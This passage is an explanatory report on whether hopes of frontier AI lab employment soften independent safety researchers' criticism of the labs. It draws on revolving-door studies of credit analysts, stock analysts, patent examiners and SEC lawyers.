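# Whether hopes of lab employment soften independent researchers' criticism of frontier AI labs

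## The claim and the people it is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits, whose researchers test the labs' models, study how such systems go wrong and comment on what the companies do. These independent researchers have the technical skill to judge a lab's safety claims, and a lab might want to hire them for the same skill. Some observers suspect that the prospect of a job softens their criticism.

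In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 March 2025, a writer asked why the effective altruism movement was so friendly to Anthropic, a company building the technology the movement fears. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and it supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. One guess was that many safety advocates "quietly hope to one day work at Anthropic or other labs" and so will not publicly denounce a future employer. The writer named nobody who had held back, offered no evidence and asked readers what they thought. Most replies did not address the jobs idea. One commenter attributed the silence to temperament, since people in the movement tend to prefer research to protest. Another said that people at Anthropic may sincerely think the safety problem is easier than the writer does.

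Taken literally, the post claims that people who want lab jobs stay silent. Most people who agree with it probably have a weaker version in mind, in which researchers do criticise the labs but choose milder words, criticise "the industry" when they mean one company, mention the worst problem late and briefly, or wait until the decision they object to is past. "Softening" covers both versions. It means making criticism milder than one's real view, through silence, tone, choice of target, emphasis or timing. Self-censorship is softening that nobody asked for and that people do to avoid a bad consequence they expect.

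The difference matters because it changes how much a piece of evidence counts. Repeated harsh public criticism from people who plainly wanted lab jobs would count heavily against the strong version but only slightly against the weak one, since a harsh article might have been harsher in draft.

"Denounce" is also a strong word. Much of the criticism is technical and concerns documents. A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published set of rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. In an external review, an outside body publishes its assessment of a lab's own safety report. A researcher can find serious fault with either without denouncing anyone, and a reviewer's choice between "inadequate" and "could be strengthened" may matter more to a lab than another angry post.

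### Who the independent researchers are

Universities once did most of the basic work in AI, but they cannot match the labs' computing power or pace. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes the nonprofits as a third path for people who want neither a company's constraints nor a university's. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, listed many successful safety organisations in the discussion under the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. Five of them come up most often in arguments about whether hopes of a lab job soften researchers' criticism.

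METR measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such work requires model access, meaning permission to test unreleased models or read internal documents, which paying customers don't get. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Redwood Research develops ways to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded some 25 years ago, is the oldest and most pessimistic of these groups and wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. The groups differ in how much they depend on the labs. METR needed the companies' cooperation to write its risk report, but MIRI can make its case without Anthropic's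 help.

MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months, trains people for all of them and for the labs too. The notice for the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, and its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from Redwood and other nonprofits. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made roughly 120 offers. Of the 123 alumni who answered its 2025 survey, 24 credited the programme with useful professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to answer it. Still, it gives a sense of how careers in this field start, and a newcomer's most valuable referee may well work at a frontier lab.

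The money comes mostly from a small circle of donors. US federal agencies have shown little interest in this research, so the nonprofits turn to philanthropists who worry about advanced AI, many of them close to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has given more than $205m since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient. Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that other donors struggle to find anything worth funding that Coefficient hasn't already funded. Some funders have personal ties to the labs, which gives researchers a reason to be tactful apart from their own job prospects.

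These researchers are not poor either. US nonprofits must declare what they pay their officers and best-paid staff, and Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, collected the figures for AI safety and effective altruism organisations. The most common level in 2023 was around $178,000. The forms leave out many people who earn under $100,000, so the true figure for all staff is somewhat lower, though Kidd thought the omission made little difference. A lab job can pay far more, but someone on such a salary does not need one to get by, so financial desperation would not explain any reluctance to criticise the labs.

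### How many of them go on to a lab

The claim matters much only if a fair number of independent researchers have a real chance of a lab job. The published figures on this are poor. No one seems to have published how many people have left METR, Redwood, Apollo or MIRI for a frontier lab. The existing figures come from training programmes, and most of them group labs with nonprofits.

MATS is the best documented. According to its 2026 recruitment notice, *Applying to MATS*, it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. An earlier notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gives the same share for alumni who finished before 2025 and adds that more than 200 of them were at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". That list combines three frontier labs with a British government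 institute, a think tank and three of the organisations meant to scrutinise the labs, so the labs could account for a quarter of the 200 or three quarters. The 2025 alumni survey does not settle the lab share either. It counts 94% of its most recent cohort, 18 people, at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the two categories overlap almost completely or one of them does not mean what its name suggests.

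An older survey provides cleaner data on a narrower question. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and Richards reported the answers of 72 people, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the aims people intend) or in the closely related field of control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* later listed three alumni in capabilities work, two of them at Anthropic doing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Few alumni, then, had gone into plain capabilities work by 2024, but the percentages don't show how many of the 49% did their alignment work at a lab.

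The firmest numbers come from a lab's own programme. Anthropic reported, on a page current in July 2026, that over 35% of past participants in its Fellows Program had joined the company full-time to work on safety. In a job advertisement for the programme, it said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. If both figures describe the same cohorts, which is not certain, about seven in eight of those who received an offer accepted it. Neither page gives the number of fellows. In the advertisement, Anthropic also asks for applicants who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so the figures describe people who already wanted to work there and reveal little about, for example, a third-year researcher at Redwood.

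People also move from frontier labs to the organizations that evaluate them. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. So did Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center first housed the METR project. People in other fields use the term "revolving door" for movement in both directions between companies and the bodies that judge them.

### Silence by contract

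Former lab staff have sometimes kept quiet because they signed non-disparagement agreements, a reason that is easy to confuse with hopes of lab employment. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to disparage the company, with their vested equity at risk if they refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry. Later that year, Anthropic gave up the non-disparagement clauses it had put in some severance agreements.

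Such agreements bind people who leave a lab, so they don't affect someone who has never worked at one but would like to. They are also written and signed, with a stated penalty, which is how reporters were able to expose them. Hopes of a job could soften criticism without any agreement or request. Both influences can affect the same person, though. A nonprofit researcher who left OpenAI in 2023 and said little about it for a year may have been protecting shares, and an outsider could not have told whether that was the reason.

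### What would have to be true

The claim sounds like one thought, but it has four parts:

1. Independent researchers want jobs at frontier labs.
2. They believe that public criticism would cost them those jobs.
3. The labs do penalise critics when they hire.
4. Published criticism is milder as a result.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that many researchers want the jobs. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors rated 56 participants on measures including whether they could get a "Job offer from AI lab safety team", and thought 41% could. MATS's summer 2026 page names both Anthropic and MIRI as examples of the "alignment organizations" its alumni join. Someone trained in that setting may not feel that moving to Anthropic means changing sides. Others in the field strongly object to this view. A critic who argued with Kidd under *AI safety undervalues founders*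 called industry machine-learning jobs among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, but also centrally responsible for the danger. People who agree with that critic do not want the jobs, so the claim does not apply to them.

Researchers who believe that labs reject critics could soften their criticism even if no lab has ever turned one down. But if that belief is false, it should fade as critics get hired and others hear about it, since many people in the field seem to know each other. If labs do punish criticism, researchers who hope to work at them have a lasting conflict of interest that only the labs can remove. If they don't, a lab could do a lot to correct the misunderstanding by saying so and hiring accordingly.

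The causal claim in "as a result" matters most and is the hardest to establish. A researcher might want a lab job, fear that criticism would hurt her chances, and still write exactly what she thinks. She might also soften her criticism for reasons unrelated to job hopes, such as a grant, a friend at the company or continued access to the lab's models.

Softening is hard to detect because it is the gap between an author's published criticism and the author's real view, which is private, though it may appear in a draft or a conversation. Inside a lab, at least, other people can sometimes see it happen. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through research papers looking for unflattering implications. But the employee said some of the effect came earlier, when people declined to start projects that they expected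 the company to block. When a nonprofit researcher drops an idea for fear of offending a future employer, there is no reviewer or marked-up draft to show that it happened.

There is some testimony that such gaps exist. While explaining to Haimes why newcomers should move to the San Francisco Bay Area, Kidd said that people in the shared offices there know a lot that never gets published, perhaps because they "can't say their honest beliefs" about some safety matters when doing so would look bad. Kidd is well placed to know, but the remark was tentative, and it was about public relations and did not mention hiring.

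Asking people directly whether they soften their criticism is of limited use. Admitting it would reveal the harsher opinion they were trying to hide, and some people will have talked themselves into the milder view and will sincerely deny softening anything. Comparing organisations is also difficult because of selection effects, where groups differ because of who joins or stays rather than because anyone changes what they say. Someone who thinks the labs should shut down is more likely to end up at MIRI than at an organisation that tests models with the labs' permission, such as METR. MIRI's public statements could therefore be much harsher than METR's even if everyone at both places said exactly what they thought.

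## How the hope of a job could change what a researcher publishes

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit finds that a lab released a model without running a test that the lab's own policy requires. She could publish the finding under her name, and next year she might apply to the same lab for a job. She withholds the criticism when

**q × (d − s) × V > B**

where:

- **q** is the chance that she will apply to that lab;
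- **d** is how far she believes the criticism would lower her chance of an offer;
- **s** is how far she believes it would raise that chance by showing her skill (the signalling effect);
- **V** is what the job is worth to her over her next best option;
- **B** is what publishing is worth to her, leaving aside her prospects at the lab.

The inequality is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature, and nobody calculates the consequences of an article this precisely. Separating the quantities is still useful because two people who disagree about whether the hope of a job softens criticism may agree on four of the five.

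In this example with invented numbers, a researcher has a 40% chance of applying for a job at a lab (q = 0.4). She thinks the criticism in her article would lower her chance of an offer by ten percentage points (d = 0.10), while the skill the article shows would raise it by four (s = 0.04). The job is worth $500,000 more to her than staying where she is. The expected cost of publishing is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.04) × $500,000, or $12,000. She publishes if doing so is worth $20,000 to her, but not if it is worth $5,000.

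If s rises to 0.12 and nothing else changes, the sum becomes 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.12) × $500,000 = −$4,000, which is an expected gain of $4,000, so she would publish even if she didn't care about the public benefit. The forum post that raised the suspicion, *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, in effect assumes that s is zero or close to it.

The $500,000 is plausible given published salaries. Anthropic has advertised a research post with base pay of $315,000 to $340,000 a year, plus equity. The most common pay level in the nonprofit filings that Kidd collected was about $178,000 in 2023. Over three years, the gap comes to between $411,000 and $486,000 before equity, although the comparison mixes pay from different years. METR is an exception, advertising base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In August 2026 it was offering up to $503,000 and still struggling to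 find people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. For someone on that salary, V would have to come mostly from equity, prestige, computing power or a belief that safety work does more good inside a lab.

B is harder to quantify. It includes her sense of duty, her standing among colleagues and the chance that the lab fixes the problem. Most of the benefit of good criticism goes to other people, so it counts in B only to the extent that she cares about them. B is also smaller if someone else is likely to publish the same point.

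### Softening one paragraph at a time

Most researchers can publish some parts of a draft and leave out others, and each part has its own d, s and B. Suppose the article in the example contains a technical account of the missing test and a paragraph accusing the lab's leaders of bad faith. The technical account lowers her chance of being hired by two percentage points because it criticizes the lab, but raises it by four because it shows her skill. The accusation lowers her chance by eight points and shows no skill. Publishing the technical account therefore brings an expected gain of $4,000, and publishing the accusation brings an expected loss of $16,000, which together give the original expected loss of $12,000.

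If the accusation is worth less than $16,000 to her, she deletes it and publishes the rest. Readers see a competent, critical article and can't tell that a paragraph is missing. On these numbers, the hope of a job would lead researchers to cut blame but keep most of the technical content. That is a much weaker effect than stopping them from publishing at all, though it could still matter if the accusation was true.

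A researcher's first harsh article may cause most of the harm to her prospects, because once a lab thinks of her as a critic, a second article adds little to d. So after she has spoken out once, she has less reason to hold back. A field could end up with a few very outspoken critics and many people who stay quiet, even though their private opinions are similar.

### When only one lab is the target

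Several labs compete for the same researchers, which lowers the expected cost of criticising any one of them. If she criticises only Anthropic and can count on a similar offer from Google DeepMind, her next best option is the DeepMind job rather than the nonprofit, and V might be only $50,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected cost drops from $12,000 to $1,200. She can't count on such an offer, but with even odds of having one, V averages $275,000 and the expected cost is $6,600. The article might also impress DeepMind, in which case her skill helps her at both labs and only Anthropic has a reason to take offence.

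Competition between labs protects her less if she would work at only one, perhaps because she thinks it is the most responsible, or if she believes every lab avoids people known for public criticism. It barely protects her if she argues that nobody should build superhuman AI, because that position offends every lab.

Job hopes should therefore soften criticism of the particular companies a researcher might join. A researcher who would never join OpenAI has no career reason to go easy on it. Similarly, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts about to change jobs inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of other firms. Writing about "the industry" instead of naming one company might also lower d, since no single lab's staff have to take it personally.

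### A penalty that nobody imposes

Because d is the penalty the researcher believes she would face, she behaves the same way whether the true penalty is ten points or zero. A lab's recruiters might not know that anyone fears a penalty.

Researchers can come to believe that leniency helps them get a job by watching whom a company hires. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model a firm that wants permission to sell a product that may be dangerous. In each period, a new expert looks for evidence of danger and can sometimes hide what they find. The firm would like to reward experts who hide evidence, but it can only promise this informally because no court would enforce the deal. If the firm deals with an expert only once, or cares little about the future, the promise isn't credible. A patient firm has a reason to keep it, because publicly hiring a lenient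 expert shows the next one that leniency is rewarded. Nobody has to make an offer or mention a job, so, as De Chiara and Schwarz point out, there is no "smoking-gun evidence" for an investigator to find.

They propose barring experts from joining the firm only if they reported no evidence against it. The firm could then no longer use jobs to reward silence, but it could still hire people with useful knowledge who had reported evidence.

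In that model the experts are right about the firm, but in AI safety a mistaken fear may also last. If researchers think that labs reject critics, those who want lab jobs stay quiet, and most of those who speak out have given up on the jobs. Few outspoken critics apply, so the labs seldom get a chance to prove the fear wrong. Publicly hiring a critic would then have the opposite effect to the one De Chiara and Schwarz describe, because other researchers would see that they can criticize labs and still be hired.

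People in neighbouring circles disagree about how large d is. In *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a post about criticism of funders within effective altruism, a software engineer at the discussion site LessWrong argued that people overestimate both the chance and the size of any penalty. The engineer also admitted to having a comfortable fallback in the software industry, which means a small V in the inequality. A commenter on the post had once attributed such fears to social anxiety, but then applied to an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. It immediately rejected the commenter for not accepting longtermism, which the commenter had already questioned in a published critique.

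That organisation may not have wanted to punish anyone. Employers often want staff who share their aims, and the commenter called the rejection "perfectly fine". But a critic loses the same chance of a job whether the employer resents the criticism or just prefers people who share its views. A lab could therefore have a positive d even if it sincerely denied penalising critics.

### Why a critic might gain

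Economists have argued about the revolving door for decades, mostly about officials who go to work for the companies they used to regulate. The older view is that such officials go easy on a future employer. Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, quotes the American politician Barney Frank, who thought that criticising a firm and then hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature". The newer view is that firms hire people for their ability, so an official who wants a job has reason to become good at the work and to show the firm that ability. In this report's terms, the older view is about d and the newer one is about s.

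Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, models how both could operate at once. The regulator in the model may later work for the regulated firm and may also collude with it while still in office. Learning the industry in order to be hired can make the regulator better at regulating. The regulator may also become more aggressive, because toughness demonstrates the knowledge that the firm looks for when hiring. Collusion could have a benefit too, because a regulator who hopes to be paid for keeping quiet about violations has a reason to look harder for them. Since such deals sometimes fail, the public learns of some violations that a less diligent regulator would have missed.

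Tough criticism signals skill only if unskilled people find it harder to produce. Finding a flaw in a lab's test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon takes expertise, but calling the chief executive reckless doesn't, even when the accusation is accurate. Che's argument therefore gives good reason to expect people who want lab jobs to publish technical criticism, but little reason to expect moral criticism from them. It is consistent with the researcher who keeps her technical finding and cuts her accusation.

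The gain also depends on how close a researcher is to being hired. Kempf builds a simple version of Che's idea for analysts at credit rating agencies, the firms that judge how likely a borrower is to default. An analyst's measured accuracy is ability times effort, plus luck. An investment bank hires every analyst whose accuracy passes a fixed bar. The analyst, who doesn't know her own ability in advance, works harder until

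**C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU**

The left side is the burden of a little more effort. The right side is how much that effort raises the chance of being hired, multiplied by the lifetime value of moving to the bank, which corresponds to V. The incentive grows with the value of the job. It is strongest when about half of analysts get hired, because extra effort is then most likely to determine whether someone gets the job. If the bank hires almost nobody or almost everybody, effort makes little difference.

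Over 40% of participants in Anthropic's Fellows Program received full-time offers, which would put the program near that peak. If a lab ranks applicants by score and criticism lowers that score by a fixed amount, the deduction also matters most to people near the hiring bar. An applicant with a 2% chance of an offer can lose at most two percentage points. The temptations to impress a lab and to placate it should therefore both be strongest among people with a realistic but uncertain chance of a job, many of whom are early in their careers.

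The future employer's profitability also matters. *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2011) models analysts who start at a rating agency and later either stay or move to a bank. The agency uses incentive pay to encourage accuracy but gets none of the benefit once an analyst has left. In the model, ratings become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more closely and when banks are more profitable. Accuracy need not move steadily in one direction as the chance of leaving rises. In this set-up, a likely exit gives the analyst more reason to build skills that a bank would pay for, but gives the agency less reason to pay for them.

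Higher lab pay can make critics either tougher or softer. In the inequality, V multiplies the difference between d and s, so a more valuable job strengthens whichever effect is already larger. If researchers believe that criticism hurts them on balance, higher pay leads them to soften it more. The accuracy result applies only to the extent that labs reward accuracy in their critics. Accuracy is also easier to judge in credit ratings, where a borrower eventually defaults or doesn't, than in a claim that a lab's safeguards are inadequate.

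Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also finds that the prospect of an industry job can have benefits, but the result gives less reason to expect tougher criticism. Salant models a utility's managers and its regulators as players in a repeated game who each hold office for a limited time. A utility has to spend heavily on plant before it earns anything back, and a regulator could later hold prices too low to repay the investment. If managers and regulators all leave office at the same time, the firm has little incentive to invest. The firm can perform better when their terms overlap, regulators can later join the firm, and each side responds to the other's past behaviour. Kempf cites Salant alongside Che to support the idea that job prospects encourage expertise, but the gain in Salant's model comes from cooperation. A comparable gain in AI safety would be a lab sharing unreleased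 models because it trusts evaluators to treat it fairly, which could make their criticism both better informed and milder.

Job prospects might also change what critics ask for. Zheng suggests in *The revolving door* that officials may try to expand the market for the services they will sell after leaving government, for example by bringing more enforcement cases or writing rules so complicated that companies need expert help. Zheng presents this as a possibility that still needs testing. By analogy, a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities has a career reason to say loudly that labs do too little testing, but not to say that they should stop building the models. Her criticism could be harsh and frequent and still lean towards problems that a lab would solve by hiring people like her.

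These models don't show which effect is larger. Kempf found evidence of both effects in data on credit analysts. Investment banks mostly rewarded accuracy, but banks whose products an analyst had recently rated also gave weight to optimism.

### Who takes these jobs in the first place

Selection effects could make METR sound milder than MIRI, starting with who chooses to work at each. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models a similar choice, in which workers of differing ability become bankers or regulators. Some choose regulatory work for its public purpose or for what they learn there. In AI safety, differences in opinion probably matter more than differences in ability.

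Another invented example shows how large the effect could be. Fifty researchers would honestly give a lab's safety report six out of ten, and another fifty would give it three. Forty of the first group and ten of the second take jobs at organisations that work closely with labs, and everyone else works elsewhere. Researchers at the organisations close to labs then give an average score of 5.4, and the others give 3.6, even though nobody has softened their criticism.

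The inequality also implies a selection effect. Someone who thinks working at a lab is wrong has a q of zero. Job hopes can affect only people who have criticisms of a lab but would still consider joining it. Their honest opinions are probably already milder than those of the field's fiercest critics, so comparing the two groups would overstate how much job hopes soften criticism.

### Telling the explanations apart

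A mild article looks the same whether its author wants a job, fears for a grant, needs access to a model or agrees with the lab. But each explanation implies something different about what should happen when circumstances change. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, used this approach to test whether companies had captured American utility regulators or the regulators were avoiding complaints and bad publicity. The evidence favoured the second explanation.

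Comparing anonymous statements with signed ones can only partly show why researchers soften their criticism. If the anonymous statements are harsher, that is evidence against the explanation that researchers sincerely agree with the labs, but it does little to show whether they fear a lab's recruiters or a funder. People who choose to speak anonymously may also be unusually angry, or less careful when nobody can hold them to their words. The best test would compare signed and anonymous statements by the same person on the same subject.

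A test more specific to job hopes is whether researchers' criticism changes after they rule out a lab job. But people often rule one out because they have come to think worse of the lab, which would sharpen their criticism anyway. A better test would use people whose chances disappeared for unrelated reasons, such as a hiring freeze or a family that cannot move to San Francisco. De Chiara and Schwarz describe research on patent examiners that used recessions in a similar way.

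The explanations can also overlap, and the wish to belong complicates all of them. *What just happened?*, an essay that criticises alignment researchers while praising their seriousness, says that some of their reluctance to be open comes from an emotional desire to stay inside "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security". Friendships at a lab might keep a researcher's criticism gentle long after the researcher has lost interest in working there. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation acted alone.

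| Observation | Job hopes | Funder pressure | Dependence on access | Sincere agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are anonymous statements harsher than signed ones by the same person? | Yes | Yes, if the employer is also hidden | Yes, if the employer is also hidden | No |
| Does criticism sharpen when a lab job becomes impossible for unrelated reasons? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it sharpen when the organisation gains a funder with no ties to labs? | No | Yes | No | No |
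| Does it sharpen when the organisation no longer needs a lab's unreleased models? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which labs get the mildest treatment? | Those the author would like to join | Those the funder favours | Those that grant access | Those the author thinks behave best |
| Who inside an organisation is mildest? | People with a realistic but uncertain chance of a lab job | Leaders and others who depend on the grant | People whose projects need access, including those who would never join a lab | People with the most favourable private opinions |
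| Are private drafts harsher than the published version? | Yes, especially about blame and motives | Yes, especially where the funder has ties or a stake | Yes, especially about the lab that grants access | No, apart from ordinary editing |

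## What other professions show about people who later join the firms they judge

Nobody seems to have run these tests on AI safety researchers, but economists have run similar ones on other professions. Such studies need repeated, comparable judgments of named firms and a record of where the people who made them later worked. Both exist for credit analysts, stock analysts, government lawyers and patent examiners. The results seem to conflict. Some studies find that people go easy on the firm that later hires them, while others find that those who leave for industry had been tougher or more accurate than their colleagues.

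### Favours to a future employer

Analysts at credit rating agencies such as Moody's sometimes go to work for the companies they rate. A high rating shortly before such a move proves little, since the company may deserve it. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) therefore uses other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Suppose an analyst's agency normally rates a company half a step higher than the benchmark agency does. If the gap grows to a full step before the analyst joins the company, but does not grow for comparable companies, the paper counts the extra half step as inflation.

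The inflation the researchers found in future employers' ratings was small, roughly 10% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), according to a later summary by the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann. Market measures of the companies' credit quality suggested that the analysts' ratings also became less informative. They should have become more informative if the analysts had rated these companies higher because they knew them well and saw strengths that others had missed. The method could miss some inflation, because if analysts at the benchmark agency also hoped to work for the company, both ratings could be too high and the gap between them would not show it.

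Stock analysts at brokerages publish earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations to buy or sell. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) examined the reports that analysts wrote in the year before they joined a company they covered. All three kinds of judgement were biased in ways that suggested an attempt to please the future employer. Pleasing an employer doesn't always mean being optimistic, because a company usually welcomes a high target price but may prefer an earnings forecast low enough to beat.

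*The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, an earlier version of the study, points out that American analysts must certify that their published opinions are their own. The bias appeared anyway, so certification looks like weak protection. Some analysts may have been sincere, though, since an analyst who comes to admire a company might both praise it and want to work there.

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about 1.02 million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each technical speciality, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner can't favour a firm by picking out its strongest applications.

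Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. Their strictest comparison accounts for how generous each examiner is and how successful each firm is in general, so lenient examiners and firms with unusually good clients can't explain the difference that remains. A particular examiner and firm might still suit each other for reasons unrelated to favours, and they ran several further tests to address that possibility.

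Leniency also showed up in the wording of the patents. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims, the sentences that define what nobody else may copy, generally by adding qualifications. The shortest independent claim in a patent grew by about 65 words on average during examination, but by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner. The data on claims contained errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct, so these figures are less reliable than the grant rates. They are still interesting for AI safety because they describe a mild form of leniency, in which the examiner objects to the application but asks for slightly less narrowing.

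### Firms that might have hired them

The suspicion is that hoping for a lab job softens AI safety researchers' criticism, and many people who hope to work at a lab never will. A study that covers only each person's eventual employer misses any leniency towards other firms that might have hired them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann used location to look for that wider leniency. If an examiner leaves for a law firm in a particular part of Chicago, other law firms nearby were probably plausible employers too. Examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for firms that never hired them but were in the same postcode as their future employer. That is more than half the 8.45-point increase for the employer itself.

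If patent examiners are lenient because they want jobs, they should be more lenient when more jobs are available. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in a year of strong growth such as 2005 as in a bad year such as 2009. In years of strong private-sector job growth, examiners granted future employers an average of 16 percentage points more patents, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. An examiner's private opinion of a law firm has no obvious reason to follow the national job market, so this comparison is close to the hiring-freeze test that would help separate job hopes from sincere agreement in AI safety. However, it covers only about 15 years, and recessions change other things besides hiring.

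Examiners might also have come to like certain firms through their work and applied to them for that reason. To rule this out, Tabakovic and Wollmann used a preference that examiners had formed before they joined the patent office. People tend to look for work near where they studied, and departing examiners did too. The examiners who later left had granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

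Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely than explicit deals. In their account, people simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favour. An AI safety researcher could easily feel the same way about a lab without thinking of it as corruption.

Under this method, an examiner who spent years hoping for a law-firm job and never got one counts as someone who stayed. If such examiners were lenient as well, the study understates how much job hopes matter.

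### People who did better work before they left

Kempf followed 245 analysts at Moody's who produced 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009. The securities were bundles of loans and similar debts that investment banks put together and sold. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank that had arranged deals Moody's rated.

Kempf judged analysts' accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their ratings. A separate team at the agency made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records by leaving a bad rating alone. Among analysts rating the same type of product at the same time, those who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by one of the banks, a relative increase of 78%. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses.

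On its own, this could mean only that banks recruit talented people. To find out whether the prospect of a job made analysts work better, Kempf looked at changes in their job prospects that they had not caused, such as a sudden change in the number of positions at investment banks or the departure of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different products. Kempf compared analysts with their own records at other times and found that accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when the likelihood of being hired rose by one standard deviation.

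That is a large effect, and it is probably the best evidence that ambition can improve a judge's work. It depends on the assumption that a colleague's departure affects an analyst's accuracy only by changing the chance of a bank job. A departure could also affect accuracy in other ways, such as by leading a manager to pay closer attention to the people who remain. The study also compares Moody's analysts with one another, so if all of them had been too generous to the banks, as a popular account of the 2008 financial crisis has it, some would still have appeared more accurate than the rest.

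The evidence on government lawyers points in a similar direction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and many of its lawyers leave for private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive.

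The lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the others, although they obtained more money in cases that ended in damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose future firms were at the 75th percentile for this specialisation obtained 28% higher damages than those whose future firms were at a typical level. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive, though this last result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Charging a chief executive risks making an enemy of someone influential, yet future defence lawyers seem, if anything, to have done it more often.

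Differences in ability could also explain why some lawyers were tougher. deHaan and colleagues allowed for lawyers' education and experience, and they argue that if talent were the only reason, good lawyers who left for other kinds of firm should have been tough as well. But they found extra toughness mainly among lawyers whose next employer would value experience of SEC cases.

Some of their other findings are less reassuring. Among lawyers bound for specialist firms, those in Washington brought criminal proceedings less often than this pattern would predict. The SEC also obtained lower damages when the defendants' law firms employed more of its former lawyers, so some of the harm may come from lawyers' friendships with former colleagues after they leave. Averages also can't show what happened in individual cases. A 2011 report by a watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight, described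 several cases in which the revolving door seemed to have weakened the SEC's work, including its handling of Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. Four years after the lawyers study appeared in a journal, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described research on whether departures had weakened SEC enforcement as inconclusive.

Stock analysts who leave brokerages for investment institutions tend to be more accurate than their peers, according to a more recent paper, *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025). Once they stop publishing, share prices reflect the available information less well, particularly for complicated companies that few other analysts cover. The public can therefore lose out when an analyst is hired, even if that analyst never softened a report.

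### Whether both findings can be true

People might do better work in general, but not when they judge the firm they want to join. Most of these studies are consistent with that, and two contain enough information to test it.

In Kempf's data, accurate ratings improved an analyst's chances of being hired by banks generally, while optimistic ratings helped only at the bank whose deals the analyst had rated optimistically. The evidence on optimistic ratings comes from a small group, since only 13% of the 245 analysts, or about 32 people, joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated.

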